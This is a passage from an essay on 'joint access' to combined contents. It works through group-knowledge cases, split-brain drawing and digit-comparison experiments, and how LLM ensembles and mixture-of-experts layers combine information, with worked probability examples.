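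Someone who can only repeat a joint conclusion in this way does not have joint access to its contents, because they can report the contents but can hardly use them to reason or to control action. They lack access because they don't understand the conclusion, not because they rely on trust, since D relies on trust too. Understanding comes in degrees. A hospital manager who hears from two specialists that a drug works and that it is safe for children may be unable to follow either study, but she can conclude that the children's ward should stock it. She therefore has joint access to the two findings, even though she could not defend either of them. The difference between repeating and understanding hardly matters for a red card and a high tone, but it does matter when a spokesperson reads out a technical report.

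In some groups, no member can even repeat the conclusion. Hiller and Randall discuss a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which the 47 members of a United Nations commission separately enter population data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this finding to the *New York Times*, which reports it as the commission's view even though no member is aware of it.

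Lackey denies that the commission knows the finding. On her account, a group has a justified belief only if some of the members responsible for the group's beliefs have it too. She also points out that the finding would not affect a commission vote on funding for programmes for Latinos. Hiller and Randall reply that a person caught off guard may also fail to act on something she knows, and that the members could have agreed in advance to let the computer's finding automatically determine the commission's vote. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, makes a similar suggestion about science. One automated system could pick out a sound result that everyone has forgotten, and another could use it to recommend developing a drug, which a scientist then approves without knowing the result.

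These replies show that a finding can guide what a group does without any member being aware of it. That may be enough for group knowledge, but it isn't enough for joint access, because a prearranged vote is a fixed response, like the opening of Ann and Ben's gate. Hiller and Randall themselves stress that groups usually have narrow purposes and structures to match, whereas a person has to cope with many kinds of situations. So neither the commission nor any of its 47 members has joint access.

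A result can be accessible in the sense that a scientist could find it in the library, or in the sense that it is already available to someone's reasoning. Joint access requires the second. Bird, in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, describes a Dr N. who publishes a discovery that everyone ignores. Dr N. and the reviewers then die, so no living person knows the result. Bird holds that science still knows it because the article remains accessible in the first sense. Faulkner agrees that the knowledge survives but sees no need to add that any person or group has it. Dr N.'s result will not be available to anyone's reasoning until somebody reads the article.

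## A split-brain patient draws a bow and arrow

We can count the people in a navigation team or a committee before asking what any of them knows, but people disagree about how many subjects there are when a surgeon has disconnected the two hemispheres of a patient's brain. In one real case, such a patient gave a joint answer that misled experienced researchers, who then worked out how it was produced.

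### How a word reaches one hemisphere

Epileptic seizures most often begin in one hemisphere, and the most violent ones quickly spread to the other. The corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres in the human brain, is the main connection between the hemispheres. Surgeons cut it in some patients with severe epilepsy, hoping to keep seizures out of one hemisphere so that the patient can at least stay conscious. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, describes a first series of operations around 1940, after which a neurologist examined the patients and found very little wrong. She thinks the surgeon had probably left part of the corpus callosum in place, and that the neurologist was not looking in the right way.

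In daily life a split-brain patient's eyes and head keep moving, so both hemispheres receive the whole scene. To prevent this, an experimenter has the patient look at a spot in the middle of a screen and shows a word to one side of it for less than a fifth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. A word on the left goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa.

In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, and each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand. So a patient shown a picture on the left typically says he saw nothing, but can point to a matching object with his left hand.

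### Three pairs of words

In 1995 the neuroscientists Alan Kingstone and Michael Gazzaniga published an experiment that Gazzaniga later retold in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). They flashed "bow" to one hemisphere of a split-brain patient and "arrow" to the other, and when he drew what he had seen, he drew a bow and arrow. At first they thought one hemisphere had somehow received both words and directed the drawing.

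They then tried "sky" and "scraper". If either hemisphere had both words, the patient might have drawn a tall building, but he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper. When they then flashed "fire" followed by "arm" to the right hemisphere alone, his left hand drew a rifle.

| Words | Hemisphere | Two separate pictures would show | Combining the words would give | The patient drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
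| Bow, arrow | One word to each | A bow and an arrow | A bow and arrow | A bow and arrow |
| Sky, scraper | One word to each | A sky and a scraper | A tall building | A sky above a scraper |
| Fire, arm | Both to the right | A fire and an arm | A gun | A rifle |

The first pair can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same picture. "Skyscraper" is an emergent target, a correct answer that requires combining the contents and that nobody can produce by placing two partial answers side by side. Gazzaniga concluded that the integration had taken place on the paper. One hemisphere had drawn its bow, and the other had then taken over the hand and added its arrow, much as Ann and Ben had combined their answers on the form.

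Suppose a patient who has both words draws the emergent object 80% of the time, while one whose hemispheres share nothing never does. A literal drawing then favours separate hemispheres by 5 to 1 (1 to 0.2), and three independent literal drawings favour them by 125 to 1. The rifle makes it unlikely that the patient always took words literally or couldn't draw compound objects. If either were true, the 80% would be 0%, and drawing a sky and a scraper would not be evidence either way.

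The control is imperfect because it used different words. Gazzaniga also wrote that each hemisphere could combine words, but the trial he described tested only the right. A stricter version would also show "sky" and "scraper" together to each hemisphere in turn. The method also needs a patient whose right hemisphere can read, and Gazzaniga says most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. His article doesn't give the number of trials.

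*Taking the high road on subcortical transfer* (Miller and Kingstone, 2005) adds that the 1995 patient never drew the emergent object for any of the ambiguous pairs. For "hot" and "dog", he used one hand to draw a dog panting in the heat rather than a frankfurter in a bun. Miller and Kingstone also tested whether two hemispheres could take turns with one hand, and found that each could draw words with either hand. This supports Gazzaniga's explanation, which requires that both hemispheres can guide the pencil.

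The panting dog is a slightly awkward example. Two hemispheres working separately could produce a hot day and a dog, but a dog panting from the heat suggests that the second hemisphere to draw took account of what was already there. If so, the sheet of paper carried information between them, as the form did when Ben read Ann's entry before adding his own. The same could happen after any of these drawings, since once the patient looks at the finished picture, his left hemisphere can see both the bow and the arrow and truthfully say so. A tester therefore can't rely on what the patient says afterwards to establish what was available before the drawing began.

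### Comparing digits across the divide

The drawings put two contents together without combining them. The neuropsychologist Justine Sergent reported something like the reverse. Her patients could judge how two digits were related when each hemisphere was shown only one, even though the information seemed to cross outside their awareness. According to *The disconnection syndrome* (Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga, 1994), two patients, L.B. and N.G., did better than chance at saying whether the digits were equal in value, but not at saying whether they were the same. Three patients could say very accurately which digit was larger. Sergent proposed that abstract information, such as a number's value, can cross through deeper parts of the brain even when information about the digit's appearance cannot.

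Seymour and colleagues pointed out that a patient can do well at the "which is larger" task by looking at only one digit. If the digits run from 1 to 9 and always differ, a hemisphere that sees a 2 should guess that the other digit is larger, and one that sees an 8 should guess that its own is. This strategy is right for 56 of the 72 possible ordered pairs, or 78%. A patient known as J.W., whom they gave the task, scored 73% with his right hand and 78% with his left, and described using this strategy.

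They then removed the advantage by using only digits one apart, such as 4 and 5, and not scoring any trial with a 1 or a 9. Seeing a 4 now gave a hemisphere no clue whether the other digit was 3 or 5. They also asked patients whether two digits were the same, and whether a digit equalled the number of dots in a pattern. The dots task requires comparing values, since a 5 doesn't look like five dots. The table shows accuracy when each hemisphere saw one item. Guessing would give 50%. Where the table gives a range, it covers the separate scores for the two hands.

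| Task | J.W. | V.P. | D.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different digits | 48–54% | 44–55% | 49–51% |
| Larger of two digits one apart | 49–56% | 57–60% | 51% |
| Digit equal to number of dots | 50–55% | 53% | 51% |

When both digits went to the same hemisphere, J.W. scored between 75% and 99% at choosing the larger, and V.P. between 84% and 94%. D.R.'s results are less informative because she scored only about 60% on that task, and her right hemisphere couldn't do the same-or-different task even on its own. V.P.'s scores of 57% and 60% are the only ones in the table that are reliably above chance, and scans showed that some fibres of her corpus callosum had survived. Longer viewing didn't help J.W. He scored 55% when equipment that moved the image with his eyes let him look for about three times as long.

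These results show that Sergent's findings do not hold for split-brain patients in general, but they do not show that Sergent was wrong about L.B. and N.G., whom Seymour and colleagues did not retest. Seymour and colleagues noted that two of three scans of L.B. had shown a small patch of tissue where the surgeon should have cut. They also conceded that some of Sergent's scores were above 78%, which the one-digit strategy cannot explain.

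Their other suggestion, which is more interesting for the committee objection, is that each hemisphere may be readier to respond when its own digit is larger, and whichever is readier acts first. If one sees a 7 and the other a 4, the hemisphere that sees the 7 responds first and the patient presses the correct button. The answer depends on how the two digits compare, but neither hemisphere knows the other's digit. As with the lamp that showed whether Ann's and Ben's cards differed, the mechanism that makes the comparison can't use either content for anything else. Seymour and colleagues therefore distinguish transferring information between hemispheres from integrating their outputs.

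So a test needs more than a question that neither member could answer alone. Two hemispheres can rank digits by racing to respond, but a race between "sky" and "scraper" wouldn't produce a drawing of a skyscraper.

Information can also cross in a degraded form. Myers (1984) found that patients could not name complex pictures and words shown on the left, but could sometimes describe their category or context. The left hemisphere might therefore know that the other word has something to do with weather without knowing that it is "sky".

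### Answers with either hand

*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) presented the strongest challenge to the classical picture. The researchers tested two patients whose scans showed a completely severed corpus callosum. The tasks included detecting, locating and naming items, such as dots, shapes and pictures of objects, that appeared on one side of the visual field. The researchers tracked the patients' eyes and varied whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech.

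Both patients did well above chance for items on either side, whether they responded by speech, with the right hand or with the left hand, including on trials where they were highly confident. The classical account predicts instead that speech and the right hand should work well only for items on the right, and the left hand only for items on the left. However, neither patient could compare an item on the left with one on the right.

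This result separates two definitions of access unity that usually agree. Speech and both hands can use either an item on the left or an item on the right, so the two items share the same consumers and look unified on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition. But the patient cannot work out whether the items match and so lacks joint access to them, which means they are not unified on Bayne and Chalmers's definition.

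*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) lists three explanations for the patients' apparent unity, which could all be partly right. Information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeon left intact, each hemisphere may control the arm on its own side, or one hemisphere may cue the other through visible behaviour. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) disputes the second explanation on the grounds that there is little evidence that such control is fine enough for pointing. Miller and Kingstone's finding that each hemisphere can draw with either hand weakens that objection considerably. But control of the arm can't explain how a patient names something on the left aloud, so some information must be reaching the speaking hemisphere by another route.

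The 2023 experiments examined one of the patients, DDC, more closely. In the first, he saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds and said whether they were the same. He did better than chance when both were on one side, but no better than chance when they were on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21% of the others, and said the opposite-side trials were much easier. A patient's sincere impression that he sees everything together is evidently a poor guide to whether he can combine what he sees.

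In the second experiment, DDC saw a square or circle on one side and then, after a pause, a question mark or an X on the same or the opposite side. He had to answer "X" if he saw an X and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. He was right 80.8% of the time when the two items were on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues took this as evidence that he could integrate information across the hemispheres when he had to do so deliberately.

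That overall figure includes the X trials, which didn't require him to remember the shape. On the question-mark trials alone he scored 68.7%. Someone who recognised the question mark and guessed between square and circle would score 50%. If DDC guessed whenever he did not know the shape, he knew it on only about 37% of these trials, since 0.37 + 0.63/2 is roughly 0.69. This score is some evidence of transfer, but the paper's description of his recollection as "almost perfect" is too strong.

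The task also used only two shapes. Seymour and colleagues mention that J.W. could name a digit shown to his right hemisphere, but only if there were at most two possible digits, and he still couldn't compare it with a digit shown to his left hemisphere. They suggest that the right hemisphere can prepare one of two spoken responses without transferring what it saw to the left. In DDC's case, the right hemisphere might have prepared "circle", and the left might have allowed that answer when it saw a question mark and replaced it when it saw an X. The spoken answer would then depend on both items even though neither hemisphere had information about both. Repeating the experiment with eight or ten shapes would be a good way to test this.

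### One centimetre of surviving fibres

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a small remnant of the corpus callosum can make a large difference. The researchers compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a man, BT, who had kept about a centimetre at the back. In one test, they touched a finger on one of the blindfolded patient's hands and asked the patient to indicate the same place on the other. BT was right in all 10 trials. The others were right in 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3, although they did well when they could respond with the touched hand.

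In 9 trials out of 10, BT could also say correctly whether an experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on his left and right. One of the patients with a complete cut got 4 out of 10. Another, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, but could accurately locate touches on that hand with her left thumb.

Brain scans support the same conclusion. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with partial cuts, even when only a centimetre of the corpus callosum was left. Only complete cuts caused widespread disruption. Drawing conclusions about divided minds from an older case therefore requires knowing exactly which fibres the surgeon left intact.

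Bekir and colleagues say that their patients with complete cuts showed none of the unity that Pinto, Neville and colleagues reported. But some of their comparisons rest on three to five trials, and they tested these patients between 6 and 34 months after surgery. The two patients in the 2017 experiments had surgery decades earlier, and according to Discover magazine, the researchers allowed that the patients' brains might have found ways to reconnect information over time. BT's case also suggests that time may matter, because he was tested almost six years after surgery, while some earlier patients with similar remnants still had selective deficits within the first six months. So both research groups may have described their own patients correctly.

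### Two subjects, one subject, or one that switches sides

Before anyone had done the operation, psychologists disagreed about whether it would divide the mind. In 1860 Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one soul into two, just as cutting a worm in half makes two worms. William McDougall was so confident of the opposite that he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to perform the operation on him if McDougall ever became incurably ill. Schechter, who tells both stories, defends a version of Fechner's answer. She argues that a split-brain patient has two thinkers with two perspectives, but holds that the patient is one person.

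The idea of two subjects fits the failures of comparison well. It also fits experiments in which patients drew a different shape with each hand at the same time. According to *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions*, the two drawings did not interfere with each other, whereas people with intact brains find this task very difficult. The idea fits less well with patients who can respond to either side with either hand, unless enough information crosses between the two subjects to explain that ability.

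*The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* (Pinto, de Haan and Lamme, 2017) proposes instead that the patient is a single conscious agent with split perception, who receives information from both sides but can't combine it. Similarly, Sperling's observers could report either of two rows of letters but not both, and nobody concludes that each row had its own observer. But it is hard to say what makes the patient one subject if it is not the ability to use the contents together. A defender could appeal to phenomenal unity, but none of these tests measures that directly.

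The philosopher Tim Bayne has defended a third view, that a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres. This explains the bow and arrow naturally, since the stream would be in one hemisphere while the patient draws the bow and in the other while he draws the arrow. Drawing two shapes at once is harder to explain. A defender would have to say that the stream switches very quickly, or that one hand can draw a simple shape without conscious guidance.

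The skyscraper test can't distinguish between these views, because each can predict that the patient will draw a sky above a scraper. If there are two subjects, each has only one word. If there is one subject with divided access, he receives both words but can't combine them. If there is one stream that switches, it contains "sky" at one moment and "scraper" at another, and loses each word when it switches.

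The test does rule out simpler versions of the two single-subject views. If one subject had had both words ready for use, the patient should have drawn a building at least some of the time. The stream also can't carry its words along as it switches, because it would then have had "sky" in memory when it reached "scraper". The patient drew a rifle even though "fire" appeared before "arm", so a short delay between two words isn't enough to stop him from combining them.

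Drawing a building wouldn't have settled how many subjects there were either. It would have shown that the two words had been combined before the patient started drawing, but there could still have been two subjects, one of which had received the other's word through a few surviving fibres.

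## Model ensembles whose combined output names both contents

Researchers can only infer how much information still crosses between a split-brain patient's hemispheres, but an engineer can decide exactly what each part of a software system receives. An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine several complete models, each able to answer alone. If each model receives only one of the two things a question asks about, the ensemble is a committee, and we know from the start which member has which content.

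### Voting, averaging and multiplying

The simplest rule is a vote, in which the models' most common answer wins. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which AI agents discuss a question, 46.4% of the systems choose their final answer this way.

The other common rules combine probabilities instead of finished answers. A language model writes by giving every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then choosing one. An ensemble can average these probabilities before it chooses. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, write the rule as

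P(next word is y) = λ₁p₁(y) + λ₂p₂(y) + … + λₙpₙ(y),

where p₁(y) is the probability that Model 1 gives to y, and the weights λ add up to 1. They describe sampling from this average as a common method, so a word with an average probability of 0.6 comes up 60% of the time. Other ensembles, as *When to Ensemble* (2025) explains, take the word with the highest average.

An ensemble can also multiply the models' probabilities for each word and then renormalise the products, dividing them by their total so that they add up to 1. Hinton (2000), in *Modelling High-Dimensional Data by Combining Simple Experts*, called this a "product of experts". If any one model gives a word a probability near zero, the product will be near zero too, whereas the average may still be fairly high. Hinton pointed out that each expert can constrain different features of the data, while the product constrains them all.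 In generating sentences, for example, one expert could make the tenses agree and another could make the verb agree with its subject.

### One model for colour and one for shape

Suppose two models take the card test, with four possible colours and four possible shapes, and the card is a red square. Model 1 receives only the colour. It gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other three colours. It has no information about the shape, so it gives each shape 0.25. Model 2 receives only the shape. It gives "square" 0.9 and each colour 0.25. The ensemble fills the colour and shape slots separately, and neither model receives the other's answer.

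Averaging gives "red" (0.9 + 0.25)/2 = 0.575. Multiplying gives "red" 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and each of the other three colours about 0.033 × 0.25 = 0.0083. These products add up to 0.25, so after renormalising, "red" has 0.225/0.25 = 0.9. Model 2 gave every colour the same probability, which has no effect on the renormalised product but pulls the average towards 0.25. The figures for "square" are the same.

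| | Average | Product | One model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct word | 0.575 | 0.9 | 0.9 for one, 0.25 for the other |
| "Red square" when sampling | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.225 |
| "Red square" when taking the likeliest word | Always | Always | 1 in 4, since one word is a guess |

An ensemble that picks the most likely word for each slot therefore gets a perfect score under either rule, as long as each model ranks the right word highest for the property in its input. Model 1 has no information about the shape, and Model 2 has none about the colour. The arithmetic handles each slot separately, so it doesn't combine them either. As with Ann and Ben's form, the two contents are first combined when the words are placed side by side.

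The form of the rule affects the score. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found that product rules consistently outperformed averaging on tasks such as writing database queries. Their product rule is weighted, which here is equivalent to taking the square root of each product before renormalising. That would give each correct word a probability of 0.63 and the full answer 0.40.

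Fu and colleagues proved that sampling from an average of models is equivalent to picking one model at random for each word. This explains the 0.33. A quarter of the time, each word comes from the model that saw the relevant property, and the answer is right with probability 0.81. Another quarter of the time, each word comes from the model that didn't see the relevant property, and the probability is 0.0625. In the remaining half, one model supplies both words, and the probability is 0.225. If the ensemble instead picked one model for the whole answer, the probability would always be 0.225. Chan and colleagues show that averaging whole answers can never make an ensemble more accurate than its best member.

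A vote on whole answers can do better. Suppose 500 copies of each model independently sample an answer. "Red square" should get about 225 of the 1,000 votes, and its closest rivals, such as "red circle" and "green square", about 117 each. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes how an answer that is only slightly more likely than the others almost always wins if there are enough independent voters. About 225 members gave the complete answer, but each of them guessed half of it, so finding a member who said "red square" would not mean finding a joint holder.

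### A favourite physicist and a favourite author

Each model can supply one word of "red square". Chan and colleagues also tried a question whose answer is harder to divide. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They scored each of 200 completions by multiplying the probabilities GPT-2 gave the whole completion under the two prompts. "Carl Sagan" scored well because it was a plausible ending to both.

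They compared these scores with the model's probabilities under a single prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author, and found a correlation of 0.958. Multiplying the results of two runs, each with one condition, therefore ranked the answers almost exactly as a single run with both conditions did. Multiplying and renormalising at every word gave a correlation of only 0.090, because it favoured bland completions such as "a great guy" that start with words likely under both prompts.

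The name "Carl Sagan" can't be divided into a part for the physicist and a part for the author, so it resembles an emergent target such as "skyscraper". It shows that the two conditions were combined. But here they were combined by multiplication, which can't reason from the conditions, just as the lamp circuit couldn't reason from Ann's and Ben's cards.

### What a tester can learn from errors

Because the colour-and-shape ensemble fills its slots separately, the probability of a complete answer to a given card factorises:

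p(colour, shape) = p(colour) · p(shape).

A tester can look for this pattern without opening the system. Suppose she shows the same red square 1,000 times to the ensemble that samples from an average. She should see roughly these results:

| | Shape right | Shape wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colour right | 331 | 244 |
| Colour wrong | 244 | 181 |

The shape is right about 57.5% of the time whether or not the colour is right, so the errors are independent. But a person who sometimes blinks at the wrong moment will miss both properties on the same trials, so their errors are correlated.

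The check needs answers that vary, so it is useless if the ensemble always picks the most likely word and never makes a mistake. It also requires that the models not read each other's answers. In Fu and colleagues' version of averaging, every model reads the words chosen so far. Model 2 would therefore read "red" before helping to choose the shape and would then have both contents, as Ben did after reading Ann's entry.

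### Independent errors from a single system

Some single models also fill slots independently. Most language models write one word at a time, but a diffusion language model can fill several gaps in one step. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ParallelBench* that such a model reads the whole prompt but chooses the words within a step independently of each other. If "New York" and "Mexico City" are both good answers, it may write "New City".

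They also analysed how an ideal model puts a list in random order. With two items, filling both places at once repeats an item half the time, while filling them one after the other always works. The model and the prompt are the same in both cases, so the errors depend on how the model writes its answer and don't show that it lacked part of the question. If a diffusion model were shown the red square and filled both slots in one step, its errors on repeated trials would be as independent as those of the two-model ensemble.

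People may sometimes make independent errors too. Peich, Husain and Bays (2013), in *Age-Related Decline of Precision and Binding in Visual Working Memory*, showed 60 people one or three coloured bars and asked them to reproduce the colour and angle of one bar from memory. When people had two seconds to look, the size of their colour error was unrelated to the size of their angle error. When they had a fifth of a second, the two were correlated, but the correlation was below 0.1. Fougnie and Alvarez (2011), in *Object Features Fail Independently in Visual Working Memory*, found that people who had entirely forgotten one feature of an object could often report the other.

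Ramaty and Luria (2025), in *Feature-Based Versus Object-Based Representation in Visual Working Memory*, reached the opposite conclusion. In five experiments, when people remembered an object's shape more accurately, they also tended to remember its colour more accurately. Ramaty and Luria object that Fougnie and Alvarez relied on the small share of trials in which people seemed to be guessing, and that asking for one feature after the other can disturb memory. These objections apply less to Peich and colleagues, who let people adjust both features at once and did not restrict their analysis to guesses. But Peich and colleagues showed at most three objects, whereas Ramaty and Luria's first experiment used five, and people may miss an object entirely more often when they have more objects to remember.

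The human evidence is therefore unsettled, but the dispute is about how memory stores objects. Neither side treats independent errors as a sign that two observers are looking at the same bar.

### Matching errors from separate systems

Correlated errors don't prove that there is a single subject either. Suppose both slots of the product ensemble use the same random number between 0 and 1 on each trial, and the sampler lists words from most to least likely. Any number below 0.9 selects the right word in both slots, and any higher number selects a wrong word in both. The ensemble now gives the full answer 90% of the time instead of 81%, and it never gets just one word right. Its errors are perfectly correlated, even though each model still receives information about only one property.

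Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a similar effect in real models. He had small language models answer the same sets of questions 30 to 100 times. When each answer used its own random numbers, he detected no tendency for the answers to particular questions to be right or wrong together. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a round shared either a random seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers, or the same worked examples in the prompt. His method could have missed small groups of related questions, but the results show that shared noise can produce correlated errors even when a model answers each question separately.

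Shared training data can explain why two models make more errors on the same cards, but not why their errors coincide on some showings of a card and not others, because what a model has learned stays the same from trial to trial. Suppose both models learned mostly from bright photographs, and each gets its word right on 95% of bright cards but only 60% of dim ones. If half the cards are dim, the models' errors will have an overall correlation of about 0.18, even if they are independent on each card. A tester who wants to use the factorisation must therefore repeat the same card.

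Separate language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

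A committee's errors can even be negatively correlated. If the ensemble picks one model at random to write the whole answer, the shape is right 39% of the time when the colour is right, but 82% of the time when the colour is wrong. A wrong colour usually means that Model 2, which saw the shape, wrote the answer.

### When every member sees the whole card

Most real ensembles don't divide the question. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) studies a setup in which every agent receives the whole question and the agents are copies of one model, differing only through random sampling. Suppose nine capable models each see the red square and vote on what it is. Each has the colour and the shape together and can reason from both, so there are nine joint holders. In this case, a tester who hears "red square" would be right to infer that someone has both contents, but wrong to infer that only one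 individual does.

A correct answer is only weak evidence of whether one model or several produced it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from 2024 and 2025 each read both sentences of a pair and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, so a correct answer favours the panel over that model by only 1.003 to 1. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%, so a correct answer slightly favours the single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) likewise reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%.

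The panels did poorly because their members made the same mistakes. Kohli used the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) to estimate how many independent votes would carry as much information as the nine actual ones. Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. This is not the number of joint holders. If the nine models always made exactly the same errors, the formula would give 1, although all nine would still have read both sentences. It would give 2 for the colour-and-shape ensemble, which has two members with independent errors but no joint holder.

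Whether identical copies have separate experiences is a philosophical question, and *Quantity of experience* argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. An engineer can test whether the copies have separate access by switching off one and checking that the other still has both contents.

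## Mixture-of-experts models and what their experts share

An engineer can switch off one member of an ensemble and test what the others can still answer, because each member is a complete model. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model can't answer questions on its own, because it is only a component of one layer. The name suggests a panel of specialists, and if different experts did handle different parts of a question, a single model would be a committee. Whether this happens depends on what each expert receives and where its output goes.

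### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block to transform the result for each token separately. Each step takes the token's current vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

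At each attention layer, the model computes two further vectors for every token, a key that indexes the information at that token and a value that contains it. It keeps both in the key-value cache. For a later token, it computes a query, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds in the values whose keys match best.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) illustrate this in *Where is the Mind?* with the text "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where feed-forward blocks combine the two names and retrieve the fact that this person plays basketball. Attention then carries that fact to the position of "plays", and the model predicts "basketball".

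### How the router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of the single block. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which the model repeats for every token at every such layer:

1. A router multiplies the token's vector by a table of learned weights, which gives each expert a score.
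2. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Each selected expert transforms the vector. The others do not run and contribute nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each output by a weight based on that expert's score, adds the results together, and adds the total to the residual stream.

Leaving out some rescaling, the formula is

x′ = x + Σ aₑ fₑ(x), summed over the selected experts e,

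where x is the token's vector, fₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and aₑ is its weight. If k is 2, the two best scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the layer makes the weights add up to 1, then the weights are 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with weights that anyone can download, has these figures according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*:

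| | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters active for each token | 104 billion (3.7%) |
| Layers | 93, of which 92 have experts |
| Experts to choose from in each of those layers | 896 |
| Experts selected for each token | 16 (1.8%) |

Each of these layers in K3 also has two shared experts that run for every token. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the layer compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and gives the same compressed vector to all 16 selected experts. It then expands their combined output back to full size and adds the output of the shared experts.

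### Why experts make poor committee members

Unlike Ann and Ben, all the experts that run at a given layer for a given token receive the same input, the token's vector. In "a red square", attention may already have added information about "red" to the vector for "square" before the experts receive it. Each expert selected for that token then receives information about both the color and the shape.

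An expert also can't read a question or produce a word, because it only turns one vector into another. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) lists the parts of such a model outside the selectable experts, including attention, the routers, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and the output stage. Each member of the colour-and-shape ensemble, by contrast, has all the parts of a language model.

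Experts need not specialize in subjects such as chemistry or history. The router responds to numerical patterns in the vector, which may not correspond to any topic a person would name. The selection changes from token to token and from layer to layer. For each token, K3 selects 16 experts in each of 92 layers, making 1,472 selections in all, and a single layer has about 7 × 10³³ possible sets of 16 experts.

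An experiment in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests that the selected experts do not each hold an indispensable piece of the question. A Qwen model that normally runs eight experts per token got 81.65% of 2,000 multiple-choice questions right. With only four experts it got 81.30%, though its score fell to 77% under a different setting of a second parameter. By contrast, if Ben left the room, the pair's score on the card test would fall to about one in four. The experts still matter to particular answers, since even in the better setting the four-expert model missed 99 questions that the model had got right with eight, and got right 92 that it had missed.

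### Two contents in one vector

Suppose two experts do supply different contents. One adds 1 to the first position of the vector to record "red", and the other adds 1 to the second position to record "square". (Real models usually represent a content as a direction across many positions, and the layer would weight each contribution.) The vector is now (1, 1). A unit in a later layer could add the two numbers, subtract 1 and replace any negative result with 0. It would give 1 for a red square and 0 for a red circle, green square or green circle.

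That result depends on the two contents together, like the 2ab term missing from James's separate squares. An ensemble of complete models processes each content to the end and combines only the results. A mixture-of-experts layer adds the experts' outputs partway through, and all the later layers work on the sum. The model also computes new keys and values from the sum, so attention can later retrieve both contents from this one position.

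Beckmann and Butlin also argue that expert routing leaves intact both the residual stream and what they call "attention streams", the links that attention creates between tokens. Routing affects only which parameters compute the feed-forward update. All tokens use the same attention layers, and every expert reads from and writes into the same residual stream.

The description so far simplifies K3. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that K3's layers form eight blocks, and that each step can draw on up to nine vectors for a token: the original one, a summary of each finished block, and the running result of the current block. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that attention in 69 of the 93 layers uses a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, while the other 24 keep an index of all earlier tokens. The experts' outputs still go into vectors that later layers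 share. That description more closely fits *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models that keeps the established transformer design. Its largest member has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token.

### "No single part holds both" depends on the parts

Even if no expert held both "red" and "square", the residual stream could. Whether any single part of the model holds both contents can therefore depend on whether we count only the experts as parts or also the residual stream.

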